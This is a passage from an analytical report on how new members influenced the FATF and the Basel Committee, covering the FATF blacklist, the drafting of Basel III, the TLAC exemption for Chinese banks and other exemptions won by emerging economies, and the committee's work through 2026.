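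The newcomers were not responsible for the stricter rules either. The FATF had been working on the accounting profession in 1998–99, before the enlargement took effect, and it was already reviewing the Recommendations on 7 September 2001, four days before the attacks on the United States. The attacks then led it to take up terrorist financing, probably sooner than it otherwise would have. Russia and South Africa had been observers for less than a year when the FATF finished the revised Recommendations, and it announced their admission the same day.

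Nauru, which was on the FATF's blacklist, may have influenced the ban on shell banks more than any new member did. In June 2002 the FATF complained that Nauru had not dealt with its offshore banks, and declared that banks with no physical presence were an unacceptable risk. A year later it banned them everywhere. The order of events isn't proof, but it suggests that Nauru gave the FATF an example of what its Recommendations should forbid.

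The evidence does link two new members to a different kind of change, in how the FATF reached other countries. Russia started the Eurasian Group. Mexico, which held the FATF presidency in 2010–11, pressed for the regional bodies to play a larger part and said that more remained to be done. The first public consultation on the 2012 revision, from October 2010 to January 2011, also took place during Mexico's presidency, but Mexico did not introduce the practice, since the FATF had been consulting the public since 2002.

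New members may have done more than this in private. The FATF holds closed plenaries and does not usually publish detailed records of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether India or China asked for the move to a risk-based approach, or whether Brazil got a clause softened. Rich countries had their own reasons to want this approach, since their banks were paying for the checks.

### Why countries outside complied

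The blacklist offers some evidence on this, because the FATF published what the listed countries did and when. Of the 15 places on the list in June 2002, 12 had passed or brought into force new laws or regulations since the start of that year. The exceptions were Nauru, Nigeria and Ukraine. Myanmar passed its law on 17 June, four days before the FATF announced its decisions, and Ukraine's president promised on 18 June that a bill introduced that week would be a priority. Governments seem to have timed their legislation to the FATF's schedule.

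All three countries that received the June 2001 ultimatum passed a law that year. But Nauru's law did not address its main problem, the offshore banks, and FATF members went on to apply counter-measures against the country.

These figures probably overstate the effect of listing. The FATF listed countries with weak laws, which had the most left to pass, and after September 2001 many unlisted governments were tightening their laws too. By June 2003, 130 jurisdictions were taking part in an FATF self-assessment on terrorist financing. Non-members took part voluntarily, which suggests that some countries cooperated without a direct threat, although filling in a questionnaire takes much less work than supervising banks. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had also started using the Recommendations in their own assessments, so countries that needed their support had another reason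 to take part.

In a 2009 study that U4 cites, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argued that blacklisting damages a country's reputation among investors, and that governments comply because money leaves or because they fear it will. A blacklist can therefore work before any money leaves. By that argument, counter-measures are needed mostly for countries like Nauru that have little ordinary investment to lose.

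The United Nations office on Africa found that some countries rushed laws through under threat of sanctions, then backed away from applying them because they lacked money, expertise or political will. The FATF partly addressed this by insisting, as it did with Russia, on seeing laws at work before it removed a country from its blacklist.

Critics object that the countries under threat had no part in writing the rules. Some complain that strong economies force unnecessary regulation on less developed financial systems, and others that a country has no formal way to dispute a decision of the plenary. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson has defended the FATF's structure by arguing that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could weaken the standards. His concern is reasonable, particularly because the FATF works by consensus, so some 200 governments would each hold a veto. His argument is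 weaker against more modest proposals, such as letting poorer countries speak for themselves in the plenary without a veto.

Poorer countries would still face the members' influence over the staff. David Lewis, formerly the FATF's top official, complained after he left that governments pressured the secretariat behind the scenes, and that he was constantly pushed to hire people from member countries.

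## The Basel Committee doubles in size as it writes Basel III, 2009 to 2010

The FATF sent evaluators to Russia, China and India before admitting them, but the Basel Committee required no such evaluation of its new members. It invited 14 of them in March and June 2009, growing from 13 members to 27, and in December it published a draft of Basel III, a much stricter set of rules for banks. How much influence the new members had on it is unclear, according to *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, published by Oxford University's Global Economic Governance Programme.

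### Why the committee admitted new members

The leaders of the G20, which brings together the G7 countries and large emerging economies such as China and India, held their first summit in Washington on 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they wrote that regulators and supervisors "in some advanced countries" had not adequately understood the risks that were building up. Those supervisors ran the Basel Committee. China, India and Brazil, whose banks had little to do with the crisis, had no seat on it.

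The leaders wanted the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to reflect "changing economic weights in the world economy", which they thought would make both bodies more legitimate. They told the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to take in emerging economies urgently, and told other standard setters to review their membership promptly. In the same week of March 2009, the forum invited every G20 country that was not yet a member (Financial Stability Forum, 2009), and the Basel Committee invited seven countries. The forum's chairman, Mario Draghi, said it needed emerging economies "to be effective and retain legitimacy" (Reuters, *Türkiye to join Financial Stability Forum*, 2009).

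The trade report *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20* suggested that the committee acted more defensively, to avoid being left behind while other bodies wrote the new rules. This is plausible because the forum became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, with emerging economies as members and a mandate to review the standard setters' work. Drezner had described how large powers took issues to small clubs to avoid objections from developing countries. But by 2009 the leaders of those powers wanted emerging economies to take part, so a club that kept them out risked losing its work to one that admitted them.

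The Basel Committee chose its new members by economic weight. In March it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. In June it invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore, which are large financial centres outside the G20 (Basel Committee 2009). Neither announcement set any conditions, and Walter notes that every country joined immediately.

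A compliance test would have been awkward because the committee did not start reviewing its own members' rules until 2012, and the United States, a founding member, had not adopted Basel II. Some candidates had a better record. India, for example, had adopted Basel I in 1992 and Basel II from 2007.

New members had the same formal rights on the Basel Committee as old ones, but the old members kept more control over its agenda. Bengtsson (2013), in *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation*, found that the FSB's steering committee largely set that agenda. The United States had three representatives on the steering committee, while Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Turkey had none.

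### What Basel III requires

Basel III focuses on the best kind of capital, common equity, which consists of shareholders' money and the profits a bank has kept. Under Basel II, a bank with $100 million of risk-weighted assets needed only $2 million of common equity. Basel III requires $4.5 million, plus a buffer of $2.5 million. A bank may use the buffer in bad times, but must then limit its dividends and bonuses. Supervisors can require up to $2.5 million more when lending in their country grows too fast. The minimum for total capital stayed at $8 million, part of which can be weaker forms of capital.

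Banks must also subtract from their capital more of the assets that could be worth little in a crisis, such as tax credits that a bank can use only if it makes a profit. Less of a bank's existing capital therefore counts towards the new percentages, so they are harder to meet than they look.

The leverage limit requires a bank's capital to equal at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they are. If a bank owns $1 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, it needs no capital for them under the risk-weighted rules but $30 million under the leverage limit.

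Two further rules cover liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. A bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of severe stress. It must also fund its long-term loans with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn suddenly, such as household deposits.

Basel III gave banks years to adjust. Under the schedule in the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the common equity minimum would rise in steps from 2013 to 2015 and the buffer from 2016 to 2019, while the liquidity rules were due in 2015 and 2018. Every member had the same transition periods. Members were still putting the last reforms into effect in March 2026, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

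### The old members chose the subjects

All of these subjects were on the committee's list before it invited new members. Five days after the Washington summit, the 13 old members published their plans in the Basel Committee's *Comprehensive strategy to address the lessons of the banking crisis* (2008). On 6 September 2009 the governors and supervisors of all 27 members agreed on the main measures, which the Basel Committee's *Comprehensive response to the global banking crisis* (2009) sets out. A detailed draft followed on 17 December. The members agreed on the overall design in July 2010 and on the percentages that September.

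| Subject | November 2008 (13 members) | September 2009 (27 members) | September 2010 (27 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of capital | Improve it | Mostly common shares and retained profits | Common equity of at least 4.5% |
| Buffers | Add shock absorbers for bad times | A buffer that varies with lending, and limits on payouts | A 2.5% buffer, plus up to 2.5% more |
| Leverage | Consider whether to limit it | Introduce a limit | Test a 3% limit until 2017 |
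| Liquidity | Supervise it better at cross-border banks | Introduce a global minimum standard | Two rules, from 2015 and 2018 |

The plans became firmer between the first two dates, and the new members may have helped turn a promise to consider a leverage limit into a decision to adopt one. They had little time to do so, because in September 2009 seven of them had been on the committee for less than six months and the other seven for less than three. Work on tighter rules had started long before they joined. The Basel Committee (2008) announced stricter treatment of complex credit products in April 2008, seven months before the G20 leaders met.

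*Timing as a source of regulatory influence* (Lall, 2015) explains why arriving late matters so much in clubs like this one. Financial rules are very technical, so officials rely on the few people who understand them, most of whom work for the largest banks. These people hear about a new project early, advise on it and sometimes help to draft it. Officials then spend months turning the idea into a long document, and by the time anyone else sees it, starting again would take too much work. Central bankers also answer to no voters, so they have little reason to block a draft to protect a group at home.

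Lall's best evidence from Basel III concerns the risk models that Basel II had let large banks use. In July 2009 the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the world's largest banks, asked the committee to keep Basel II's approach to measuring risk. In April 2010, four months after the draft came out, an association of 5,000 small American banks and a worldwide association of credit unions argued against relying on the models, but the committee kept them.

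Lall wrote about banks, but his argument extends easily to governments. The new members were better placed than the small American banks, because they had seats before the draft appeared, but worse placed than the founding members, who had picked the subjects and done the early work. A supervisor from Indonesia who joined in June 2009 had six months to change the draft, probably with fewer staff than the Americans or the British. Regulators from one emerging economy told Walter that they lacked detailed data on their own banks, which limited their part in some technical discussions.

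Still, the work already put into the draft can't explain everything. The committee settled the percentages only in September 2010, when the new members had belonged for over a year. Lall attributes the fairly low minimum of 4.5% to the large banks' early access, and points to the lobby group's forecast that a two percent increase in capital requirements would reduce output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The committee's own study estimated a loss of 0.38%. But the lobby group published its forecast in June 2010, six months after the draft. This looks more like successful late lobbying than an early advantage, and the new members could have lobbied late too.

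### The United States against Europe

Walter found that the main dispute over the capital and liquidity percentages in 2009 and 2010 was between the United States and Europe, not between rich countries and emerging economies, and that it was no worse than the disputes over earlier Basel rules.

The July 2010 agreement kept the draft's structure and most of its main elements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Basel III Capital and Liquidity Reforms Modified but Remain Largely Intact* (2010). The changes the committee made that summer mostly answered complaints from banks. It let them count toward their capital a limited amount of some assets that the draft had excluded, including certain tax assets and the right to collect payments on mortgages. It also widened the range of bonds that counted as easy to sell. The leverage limit drew the most criticism, largely from European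 banks and their associations, who said it punished banks for holding safe assets. The committee kept the limit but added a long transition period and a review.

The new members may have stayed out of the fight over capital because the largest of them had little to lose from a higher minimum. China set a minimum leverage ratio of 4% in 2012, above Basel III's 3%. IndraStra's *China and Basel III* (2018) counts nine jurisdictions with rules stricter than Basel III, of which only China and India were not rich. A country that wants a stricter rule than the founding members do cannot pull the minimum down, so the danger that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described did not arise with these two. It could have arisen with others, such as Argentina or Indonesia, but neither appears to have tried to block the higher minimum.

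China expected to gain influence. In September 2009 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that joining the FSB and similar bodies would increase China's "discourse power", meaning its say in writing financial rules. Emerging economies won several exemptions from parts of Basel III, mostly after 2010.

### Who answered the consultation

Anyone could comment on the December 2009 draft until April 2010. Bengtsson sorted the 213 responses by type of sender and by whether the sender came from an advanced economy or an emerging market. He counts South Korea and Hong Kong as emerging markets. Senders from advanced economies wrote 86% of the responses. Banks, other financial firms and their associations sent 157, or 74%, about the same share as for Basel II. Bengtsson gives this share as 77%, which does not match his counts.

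By contrast, 8 of the 18 regulators that replied came from emerging markets. Bengtsson's explanation is that most regulators in advanced economies already had seats on the committee or other ways of influencing it. He also found that regulators' share of all responses fell from about 20% for Basel II to 8% for Basel III, possibly because many former letter writers were now members.

If he is right, the enlargement moved part of the argument from published letters into closed meetings. This makes the influence of new members harder to trace, because there is no public record of what they argued in those meetings comparable to the letters that the Reserve Bank of India and the People's Bank of China wrote about Basel II.

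The financial industry in emerging markets sent only 17 responses, against 140 from the industry in advanced economies. Supervisors negotiating for their countries rely partly on local banks for figures and objections. By Lall's argument, the new members' supervisors had less of this help than their colleagues from New York or London.

### Which banks and countries gained

Bengtsson also tried to work out who would gain from Basel III. He used the committee's impact study, which applied the whole package at once to 263 banks' accounts as of the end of 2009. The study compared large, internationally active banks that had more than €3 billion of high-quality capital with the other banks.

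| | Large banks | Smaller banks |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity ratio, old rules | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Common equity ratio, Basel III | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Increase in risk-weighted assets | 23% | 4% |
| Leverage ratio (3% required) | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 30-day liquidity ratio (100% required) | 83% | 98% |
| Long-term funding ratio (100% required) | 93% | 103% |

The large banks did worse than the smaller ones under every new rule. Their common equity ratio fell to 5.7%, above the new minimum but below the 7% needed with the buffer, while the smaller banks already had enough on average. Basel II, by contrast, had allowed large banks to cut their capital the most.

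Griffith-Jones and Persaud had expected a committee that included emerging economies to be tougher on the largest banks, and it was. But these banks lost most under the new rules because they traded more and relied more on complex forms of capital. The crisis had shown that both were dangerous, so the 13 old members would have had the same reason to act without the new ones. Bengtsson does not claim that the new members caused the change, though he thinks it not unlikely that the committee's new composition affected the outcome.

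He also concluded that Basel III still favoured the older member countries, but his numbers support this only weakly. The impact study gave no results for individual countries, so he inferred how each group fared from its mix of banks. Smaller banks did better under Basel III, and they made up 67% of the banks sampled in older member countries but only 20 of the 41 sampled in seven emerging markets.

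Even if this reasoning is sound, the gap is small. The common equity ratio fell by 5.4 percentage points at large banks and 2.9 at smaller ones. Weighting those figures by the mix of large and smaller banks in each group of countries gives an average fall of 3.7 points in the older member countries and 4.2 points in the emerging markets.

The calculation also assumes that a large bank in India lost as much as a large bank in Germany. This is doubtful, because Bengtsson himself says that banks suffered less if they mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans, as many large emerging-market banks did. If large emerging-market banks lost 4.5 points instead of 5.4, the gap would disappear.

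The sample also covered large banks much more fully than smaller ones, and coverage of the smaller ones varied from country to country. The low share of smaller banks in emerging markets may therefore only reflect which banks took part. Bengtsson's table has 115 large banks and 158 smaller ones, which makes 273, not the 263 he reports. He asks readers to treat the result with caution.

He looked for support in other studies, but their findings conflict. BBVA, a Spanish bank with a large business in Latin America, estimated that a 20% increase in capital would reduce growth by 2% worldwide and by 3% in emerging markets. A 2012 FSB survey of the reforms' effects on developing countries found few signs that banks were cutting back there. Basel III clearly set stricter requirements for large banks than for small ones, but this evidence doesn't show which countries it favoured.

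### Separating the crisis from the new members

The crisis led to both the stricter rules and the new members, so the two would have appeared together even if the newcomers had never spoken at a meeting. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the enlargement with the stricter rules. The crisis does not deserve all the credit either, because the newcomers could have blocked the rules and did not.

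The order of events suggests that the crisis mattered more, since the old members had chosen every main subject by November 2008. Some of them also tightened their own rules without waiting for the committee. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, which included measures that had little chance of international agreement, and Switzerland set higher requirements than Basel III. Countries willing to do this alone would probably have agreed on a stricter common rule without China or Brazil.

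A good comparison would be a similar club that went through the crisis without admitting anyone, but the same pressure from the G20 led other financial clubs to admit new members too. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (2009), which sets standards for payments between banks, announced in July 2009 that nine more central banks had joined, including those of Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The international body of securities regulators had already invited Brazil, China and India onto its main technical committee in February.

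Basel II offers a partial comparison with Basel III, because it also followed a financial crisis but the committee wrote it without new members. Lall notes that the Asian financial crisis was part of the reason for Basel II, and that the committee meant it to be stricter than Basel I. Basel II ended up looser for large banks, whereas Basel III was stricter. That is consistent with new members having made the difference, but the 2008 crisis also gave the founding members' governments a much stronger reason to be strict. It brought down banks in their own countries, and their taxpayers paid for the rescues, while the Asian crisis did most of its damage in countries such as Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea.

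A club that widened without a crisis would also be a useful comparison. The ICH comes closest, since Brazil and China joined it in 2016 and 2017 for reasons unrelated to any failure of drug regulation. But its guidelines cover such different matters that we can learn little about bank capital from it.

Comparing clauses within Basel III may be more useful. The crisis is enough to explain a rule that the United States and Europe already wanted, such as more common equity, but it explains much less about a clause that mainly helps countries with few bonds for their banks to hold. The 30-day liquidity rule favours government bonds, and Bengtsson cites research that some Asian countries had too little public debt for their banks to meet it easily. Supervisors from those countries had an obvious reason to ask for another way to comply, and some of them had been on the Committee since 2009 and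 could refuse to agree without one.

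## The exemptions emerging economies won in banking rules, 2010 to 2017

Emerging economies got gentler treatment in four areas of the banking rules between 2010 and 2017. In trade finance, liquidity and government bonds, some rich countries wanted the same treatment, so it is hard to tell how much the new members achieved by themselves. The fourth area, a rule for the world's largest banks, is different because the exemption helped only China.

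### China's banks and the loss-absorption rule

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) keeps a list of about 30 banks whose failure could set off a wider crisis. In 2008 governments rescued such banks with public money, and the FSB wanted shareholders and bondholders to bear the losses instead. The authorities would cancel some of a failing bank's debt or turn it into shares so that the bank could keep running. This only works if the bank has enough suitable debt, so the FSB proposed a minimum for capital and such debt together, called total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC).

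The draft of November 2014 proposed a minimum of 16% to 20% of risk-weighted assets. It also said that banks based in emerging markets "will not, initially, be subject" to the requirement. GlobalCapital's *Why carving China's banks out from TLAC is wrong* quotes and criticizes that sentence. The only emerging-market banks on the list were three Chinese ones: Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China.

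The FSB asked the public whether the exemption reflected "different market conditions" and when it should end. Bank of China Frankfurt Branch's *Feedback on TLAC proposal term sheet* sets out the Chinese banks' case. Western banks borrow much of their money from investors, but deposits made up 80% of the three Chinese banks' debts, so the rule would force them to restructure their funding. China's bond market could hardly absorb the new debt if all three sold it at once. The main buyers of bonds in emerging markets were other banks and insurers, and the largest banks would have to deduct any TLAC debt issued by one another. Selling abroad was also difficult, because of capital controls and because foreign investors knew little about these banks.

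These are good reasons to give the banks more time, but not to exempt them permanently. If a bank funded almost entirely by deposits fails, it has little other debt to absorb the losses, so depositors or taxpayers must pay, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

Members of the Hong Kong Association of Banks (2015) disagreed about the exemption. Some thought it was justified, and that the FSB should decide when to end it only after the rule was in force in rich countries. Others wanted it to last for a fixed period, with a firm commitment to comply, because Chinese and Western banks competed in Hong Kong. The Italian banks' association, the Associazione Bancaria Italiana, also argued against exclusions, though it opposed the whole rule.

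The FSB received 62 letters in its TLAC consultation, according to its *Overview of the post-consultation revisions to the TLAC Principles and Term Sheet* (2015). Its *Public responses to the November 2014 consultative document* (2015) lists 57 of them. Chinese banks and their association sent eight, including five from foreign offices of Bank of China. The list includes Uganda's central bank but no Chinese regulator. China had a seat on the FSB and Uganda did not, which fits Bengtsson's suggestion that regulators stop writing letters once they can speak in meetings.

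### What the final rule required

The FSB published the final rule in November 2015. It set the same percentages for every bank it covered but gave banks based in emerging economies later deadlines (FSB 2015). The last column below applies the rule to a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| Minimum | Rich-country banks | Emerging-economy banks | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of risk-weighted assets | January 2019 | January 2025 | $160 billion |
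| 18% of risk-weighted assets | January 2022 | January 2028 | $180 billion |

A bank must also meet a minimum of 6% of its total exposures, rising to 6.75% on the later date. If this bank had exposures of $2,000 billion, 6% would be $120 billion, so it would have to meet the higher risk-weighted figure of $160 billion.

The ordinary Basel III minimum for total capital, 8% or $80 billion, counts towards the $160 billion. The bank can meet much of the rest with debt, which costs it less than shareholders' money. Banks must also hold capital buffers in addition to these minimums. Bank of China Frankfurt Branch put the requirement for major Chinese banks at 11.5% including buffers, which implies buffers of 3.5%. From 2022 until the end of 2024, a rich-country bank of this size with the same buffers therefore needed $215 billion, while a Chinese bank needed $115 billion.

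This advantage was probably worth less than the $100 billion gap suggests. The FSB estimated in its impact studies that the rule would raise interest rates for the average borrower by 0.022 to 0.032 percentage points. That estimate is for the listed banks in general, and Chinese banks expected to pay more because they were starting almost from nothing.

The FSB required banks in emerging economies, including China's, to comply sooner if their country's corporate bond market reached 55% of GDP within five years. This ties the extra time to the reason for it, since a country with a deep bond market can no longer say that nobody will buy its banks' debt. The count includes bonds issued by banks and other financial firms, so every TLAC bond that a Chinese bank sold would bring China slightly closer to the threshold.

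China did not reach 55% by the FSB's measurement in November 2018. The FSB had planned to review in 2019 whether 55% was the right figure, but dropped the review because the Chinese banks were already preparing to comply before 2025, according to its *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019).

The final rule was worse for China than the draft, in which the exclusion for emerging markets had no end date. The South China Morning Post's *China banks face instability on shake-up of funding base* reported that many in the industry had expected the exclusion to stay. The FSB says its changes followed the consultation and the impact studies. The final rule gave Chinese banks about nine years to reach 16% and 12 years to reach 18%, close to the 10 to 12 years the Frankfurt branch had requested if the FSB insisted on including emerging markets.

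### How China's banks complied

China did not ask for more time. Its regulators published draft rules with the 2025 levels in September 2020, as Caixin's *China to Set New Rules to Keep ‘Too Big to Fail’ Banks* (2020) reported. The final rules, issued in 2021, contain both sets of levels and dates, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC, CBIRC and MOF Issue Administrative Measures on the Total Loss-absorbing Capacity*.

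The banks left most of the borrowing until late. Early in 2024, ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China announced plans to sell 260 billion yuan of TLAC bonds, the rating agency S&P Global reported. ICBC sold the first 30 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) that May, less than eight months before the deadline, according to *ICBC Is China's First Big Bank to Issue Loss-Absorbing Bonds* (Qi, 2024).

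The first disclosures, for the end of March 2025, showed all four banks covered by the January deadline had met it. China Construction Bank had joined the list since the draft. The four banks' ratios ranged from 20.5% to 21.9% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 20% including buffers, according to S&P Global's *China Banking Brief* (2025). These margins were thin by international standards. A fifth Chinese bank, Bank of Communications, joined the list later and has until 1 January 2027 to reach 19.5%. It reported 18.7%, the lowest of 28 global banks in the trade report *First Chinese TLAC ratios trail global peers*.

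The four banks may also count China's deposit insurance fund towards the requirement, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If each bank counted the full 2.5%, all four would have missed the minimum without it, with ratios between 18.0% and 19.4%. The Frankfurt branch had asked for this in its letter. But the concession was not only for emerging economies, since Japan's banks also count a deposit insurance fund towards theirs.

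S&P Global expects the Chinese government to support these banks before their TLAC bonds take losses. It expects the same of Japan, but does not assume it when rating Western banks' bonds. If S&P is right about China, the country has met the rule's percentages without achieving its main purpose, which was to spare taxpayers.

The 2028 minimum will be harder to meet, because the four banks will need 22% with the same buffers and none had that much in March 2025. Chinese banks have since added 500 billion yuan to their margin above the minimum, according to a headline that appeared with *CCB stands apart as Chinese banks diverge on G-Sib indicators*.

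### Did China's seat win the exemption?

GlobalCapital called the exemption "extortion". It argued that the FSB's chairman, Mark Carney, had promised a deal by November 2014 and granted the exemption to get China's agreement. It offered no evidence from inside the negotiations, but some such bargain is likely. The exemption was already in the draft before any Chinese bank had written a letter, and only Chinese banks would benefit. Other governments had no reason to propose it except to get China's agreement or answer its objections.

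The details also suggest that the FSB was accommodating China rather than applying a general principle. The exemption depends on where a bank has its headquarters. Some Hong Kong banks asked why it should not also cover Western banks' subsidiaries in emerging markets, many of which rely on deposits too. Brazil and Mexico both host units of global banks that the authorities would deal with separately in a failure, so these units need their own TLAC. The bond market is a constraint in both countries, but neither got extra time. One could reply that a Western parent can raise money at home and pass it down, though this defeats some of the point of letting units fail separately.

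This is therefore the best example in banking of a new member changing a rule for itself, though it is unclear from this case whether China's seat or the size of its banks mattered more. In 2014 the three Chinese banks were among the largest in the world, and a rule for global banks would have looked odd if China had refused to apply it. Walter's interviews suggest that Chinese officials became more confident about shaping the rules only after 2016, when they had already won this exemption.

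China got more time to meet the rule, but the requirement itself was not weakened. The FATF's action plan for India similarly set dates by which India had to meet the ordinary standard. Gilligan's model predicts permanently lighter obligations for reluctant members, but China's lighter obligation expires in 2028.

### Trade finance

Exporters often do not trust a foreign buyer to pay. The buyer's bank can solve this with a letter of credit, a promise to pay once the exporter has shipped the goods. Banks seldom lose money on these promises, which usually last a few months and are secured by the goods.

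The December 2009 draft of Basel III would have counted letters of credit at full value under the leverage limit, which does not adjust for risk. The risk-weighted rules counted short-term ones at only 20%. Under a 3% leverage limit, a $10 million letter would have required $300,000 of capital, compared with $60,000 if 20% of its value counted. Emerging economies feared that banks would charge more for trade finance or stop offering it, which would hurt countries whose exporters depend on it.

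According to Walter, the emerging economies got a satisfactory outcome partly because large development banks and European members of the Basel Committee raised the same concerns between 2009 and 2011.

The committee gave way in stages, starting with two changes to the risk-weighted rules in October 2011. Banks that used their own models no longer had to treat a three-month letter of credit as if it lasted a year. Banks on the standard weights could in some cases treat a trade claim on a bank in a poor country as safer than a claim on that country's government. The committee left the leverage limit unchanged then, but in January 2014 it cut the share of a short-term letter of credit that counts toward the limit from 100% to 20%.

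New members probably did not decide the lower figure for letters of credit. European governments had their own exporters and banks to protect, and the change applies to all banks that issue letters of credit, in any country. The countries with the most at stake were poor ones outside the committee, and the development banks spoke for them. The lower figure brought the leverage limit closer to the real risk of this lending. The limit was meant to ignore estimates of risk, so the change weakens it, but only for a small and fairly safe part of banks' business.

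### Countries with too few safe assets

Basel III's 30-day liquidity rule favours government bonds, which are scarce in a country whose government has borrowed little. If such a country's banks need $100 billion of liquid assets in the local currency, but only $60 billion of bonds are left after other investors have bought theirs, the banks cannot all comply, however well they are run.

The committee promised in July 2010 to find a solution for such countries, and its final text of January 2013 allows three. The central bank can promise, for a fee, to lend to banks in a crisis, and the promise counts as a liquid asset. Banks can hold foreign government bonds against needs in domestic currency. Or they can hold more of the second-best assets, such as highly rated company bonds, counted at a larger discount to market value. In the example, the central bank could promise to lend the missing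 $40 billion.

To use one of these, a country must show that the shortage is real and has long-term causes, and undergo an independent peer review. The fee is supposed to leave banks no better off than if they had bought the bonds.

Australia and South Africa, which joined the Basel Committee in the same year, both used the central bank's promise. Australia is rich, so this was not a dispute between rich and emerging economies. South Africa did get a clause that suited it, but Australia needed the same clause, so South Africa's success is not good evidence of a small member's influence. The United States had plenty of government bonds and little reason to object.

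Australia stopped needing the exemption after its government borrowed heavily during the pandemic. In 2021 its banking regulator told banks to stop relying on the central bank's promise by the end of 2022. The exemption had no automatic trigger like the one in the TLAC rule, but it ended for a similar reason.

The exemptions mostly adapted the liquidity rule to local conditions, but they also weakened it a little. The rule was meant to make banks less dependent on central banks in a crisis, and the exemptions let some banks rely on a central bank's promise to lend.

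A smaller clause is more likely to be the new members' work. It lets supervisors allow banks that follow Islamic law to count Islamic bonds as liquid assets, since these banks cannot hold ordinary interest-paying bonds. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Turkey, which all have Islamic banks, joined the committee in 2009. Islamic banking was tiny or absent in the founding members, so it is hard to see who else would have pressed for this.

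### Government bonds

Under the standard weights, a bank that lends to a government rated BBB must count half of the loan when calculating the capital it needs. If it holds $100 billion of the government's bonds, it counts $50 billion and, at the 8% minimum, needs $4 billion of capital. But under national discretion, a country may set a lower weight, usually zero, for banks' holdings of its own government's debt in its own currency. At a zero weight, the bank needs no capital for the bonds under the risk-weighted rules.

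Basel II already allowed this discretion before the new members joined. After the financial crisis, some members proposed ending zero weights, arguing that governments can default and that their banks would then fail too. Walter reports that several rich and emerging members opposed the change. In December 2017 the committee acknowledged that it had no consensus, and countries could keep using zero weights.

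Both groups had the same interest, because a positive risk weight makes it more expensive for banks to hold government bonds and so raises the government's borrowing costs. Italy, whose banks hold a great deal of its debt, had as much to fear from this as India or Brazil. Since the committee decides by consensus, the proposal would probably have failed even if the new members had not joined.

This case comes closest to the danger Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, that reluctant members stop a club from tightening its rules. But the reluctance did not come from admitting new members. The committee did not weaken or delay an existing rule. It also did not adapt one to local conditions, since rich and poor countries alike kept the right to treat their own debt as risk-free.

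Zero risk weights on government bonds protect emerging economies less than they protect rich ones. Subsidiaries of global banks often use their own models, which give emerging-market government bonds a positive weight. In Mexico, where foreign banks dominate, this can raise the cost of government borrowing whatever the Mexican regulator decides. Walter gives this as a reason for emerging economies to want a seat in the rule-making club, since the rules foreign supervisors apply to parent banks can affect them as much as their own rules do.

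### National discretion in the 2017 text

The committee finished Basel III in December 2017. Walter counts 22 "national discretion" clauses in the final document. They cover the weights on government debt and whether banks must count their central bank deposits under the leverage limit. The count doesn't measure how much each clause matters, and without a similar count for Basel II, it doesn't show that new members increased the number.

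Walter argues that discretion made it easier for emerging economies to accept membership, since their financial systems differ a lot from those of the founding members. In 2017 Wimboh Santoso, the chairman of Indonesia's financial regulator, defended the zero risk weight on Indonesian government bonds by saying that his agency "will always prioritize national interests" when it applied international standards. Most rich countries also give their own government bonds a zero weight.

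The committee wrote its standards for "internationally active banks" but deliberately never defined the term, which gives countries their widest discretion. The United States can therefore apply Basel III to a small number of its largest banks, while the European Union applies it to almost all of its banks. The United States and some EU countries were on the committee long before China and India joined.

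The 2017 text also limited how far large banks could use their own models and relied more on standard risk weights. Walter thinks this broadly helped countries with less sophisticated banks. Those countries had complained about the models since 2001. The new members were on the committee this time, but the models had also performed badly in the crisis, and many regulators in rich countries no longer trusted them.

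## The larger Basel Committee keeps working, and founders fall behind, 2012 to 2026

Since 2009 each of the Basel Committee's 14 new members has been able to hold up a text. If those members were more reluctant than the founders, the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predicts that the committee would struggle to agree on anything new or strict. Instead it kept publishing standards, and the delays came when members had to write them into national law. The United States, a founding member, was among the slowest.

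### Did the committee slow down?

Walter counted the standards that the committee published each year from 1988 to 2018. The number rose after the financial crisis, peaked in 2014 and then fell, but in 2018 it was still well above the pre-crisis level. The FSB's output of policy documents rose too, but that comparison is less telling because the FSB's predecessor did so little that almost any successor would have looked active by comparison.

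These counts rule out complete deadlock, but they are a flawed measure of how well the enlarged committee worked. A revision of an old standard counts as much as a new one. Walter thinks the counts understate the committee's work, because individual standards have grown longer. The standard on market risk, which covers losses on assets that banks trade, grew from 56 pages in 1996 to 136 in 2019. But longer standards aren't always stricter, since some of the extra pages may contain exemptions, and they are harder for a supervisor with few staff to apply.

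The counts also leave out proposals that failed, such as the plan to end zero risk weights on government bonds, which took years of work and produced no standard. They don't measure how long an agreement took, either. Members settled the main percentages of Basel III in September 2010 but did not finish the package until December 2017.

Finally, the crisis would have increased a 13-member committee's output too, so Walter's counts can show at most that 14 extra vetoes did not cancel out the increase.

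The committee has also taken up new subjects since the period his counts cover, and it now has a standard for banks' holdings of cryptoassets such as Bitcoin, which barely existed when the new members joined. In March 2026 the governors and supervisors who oversee the committee endorsed a review of that standard and of the one for the world's largest banks.

### How the committee grades its members

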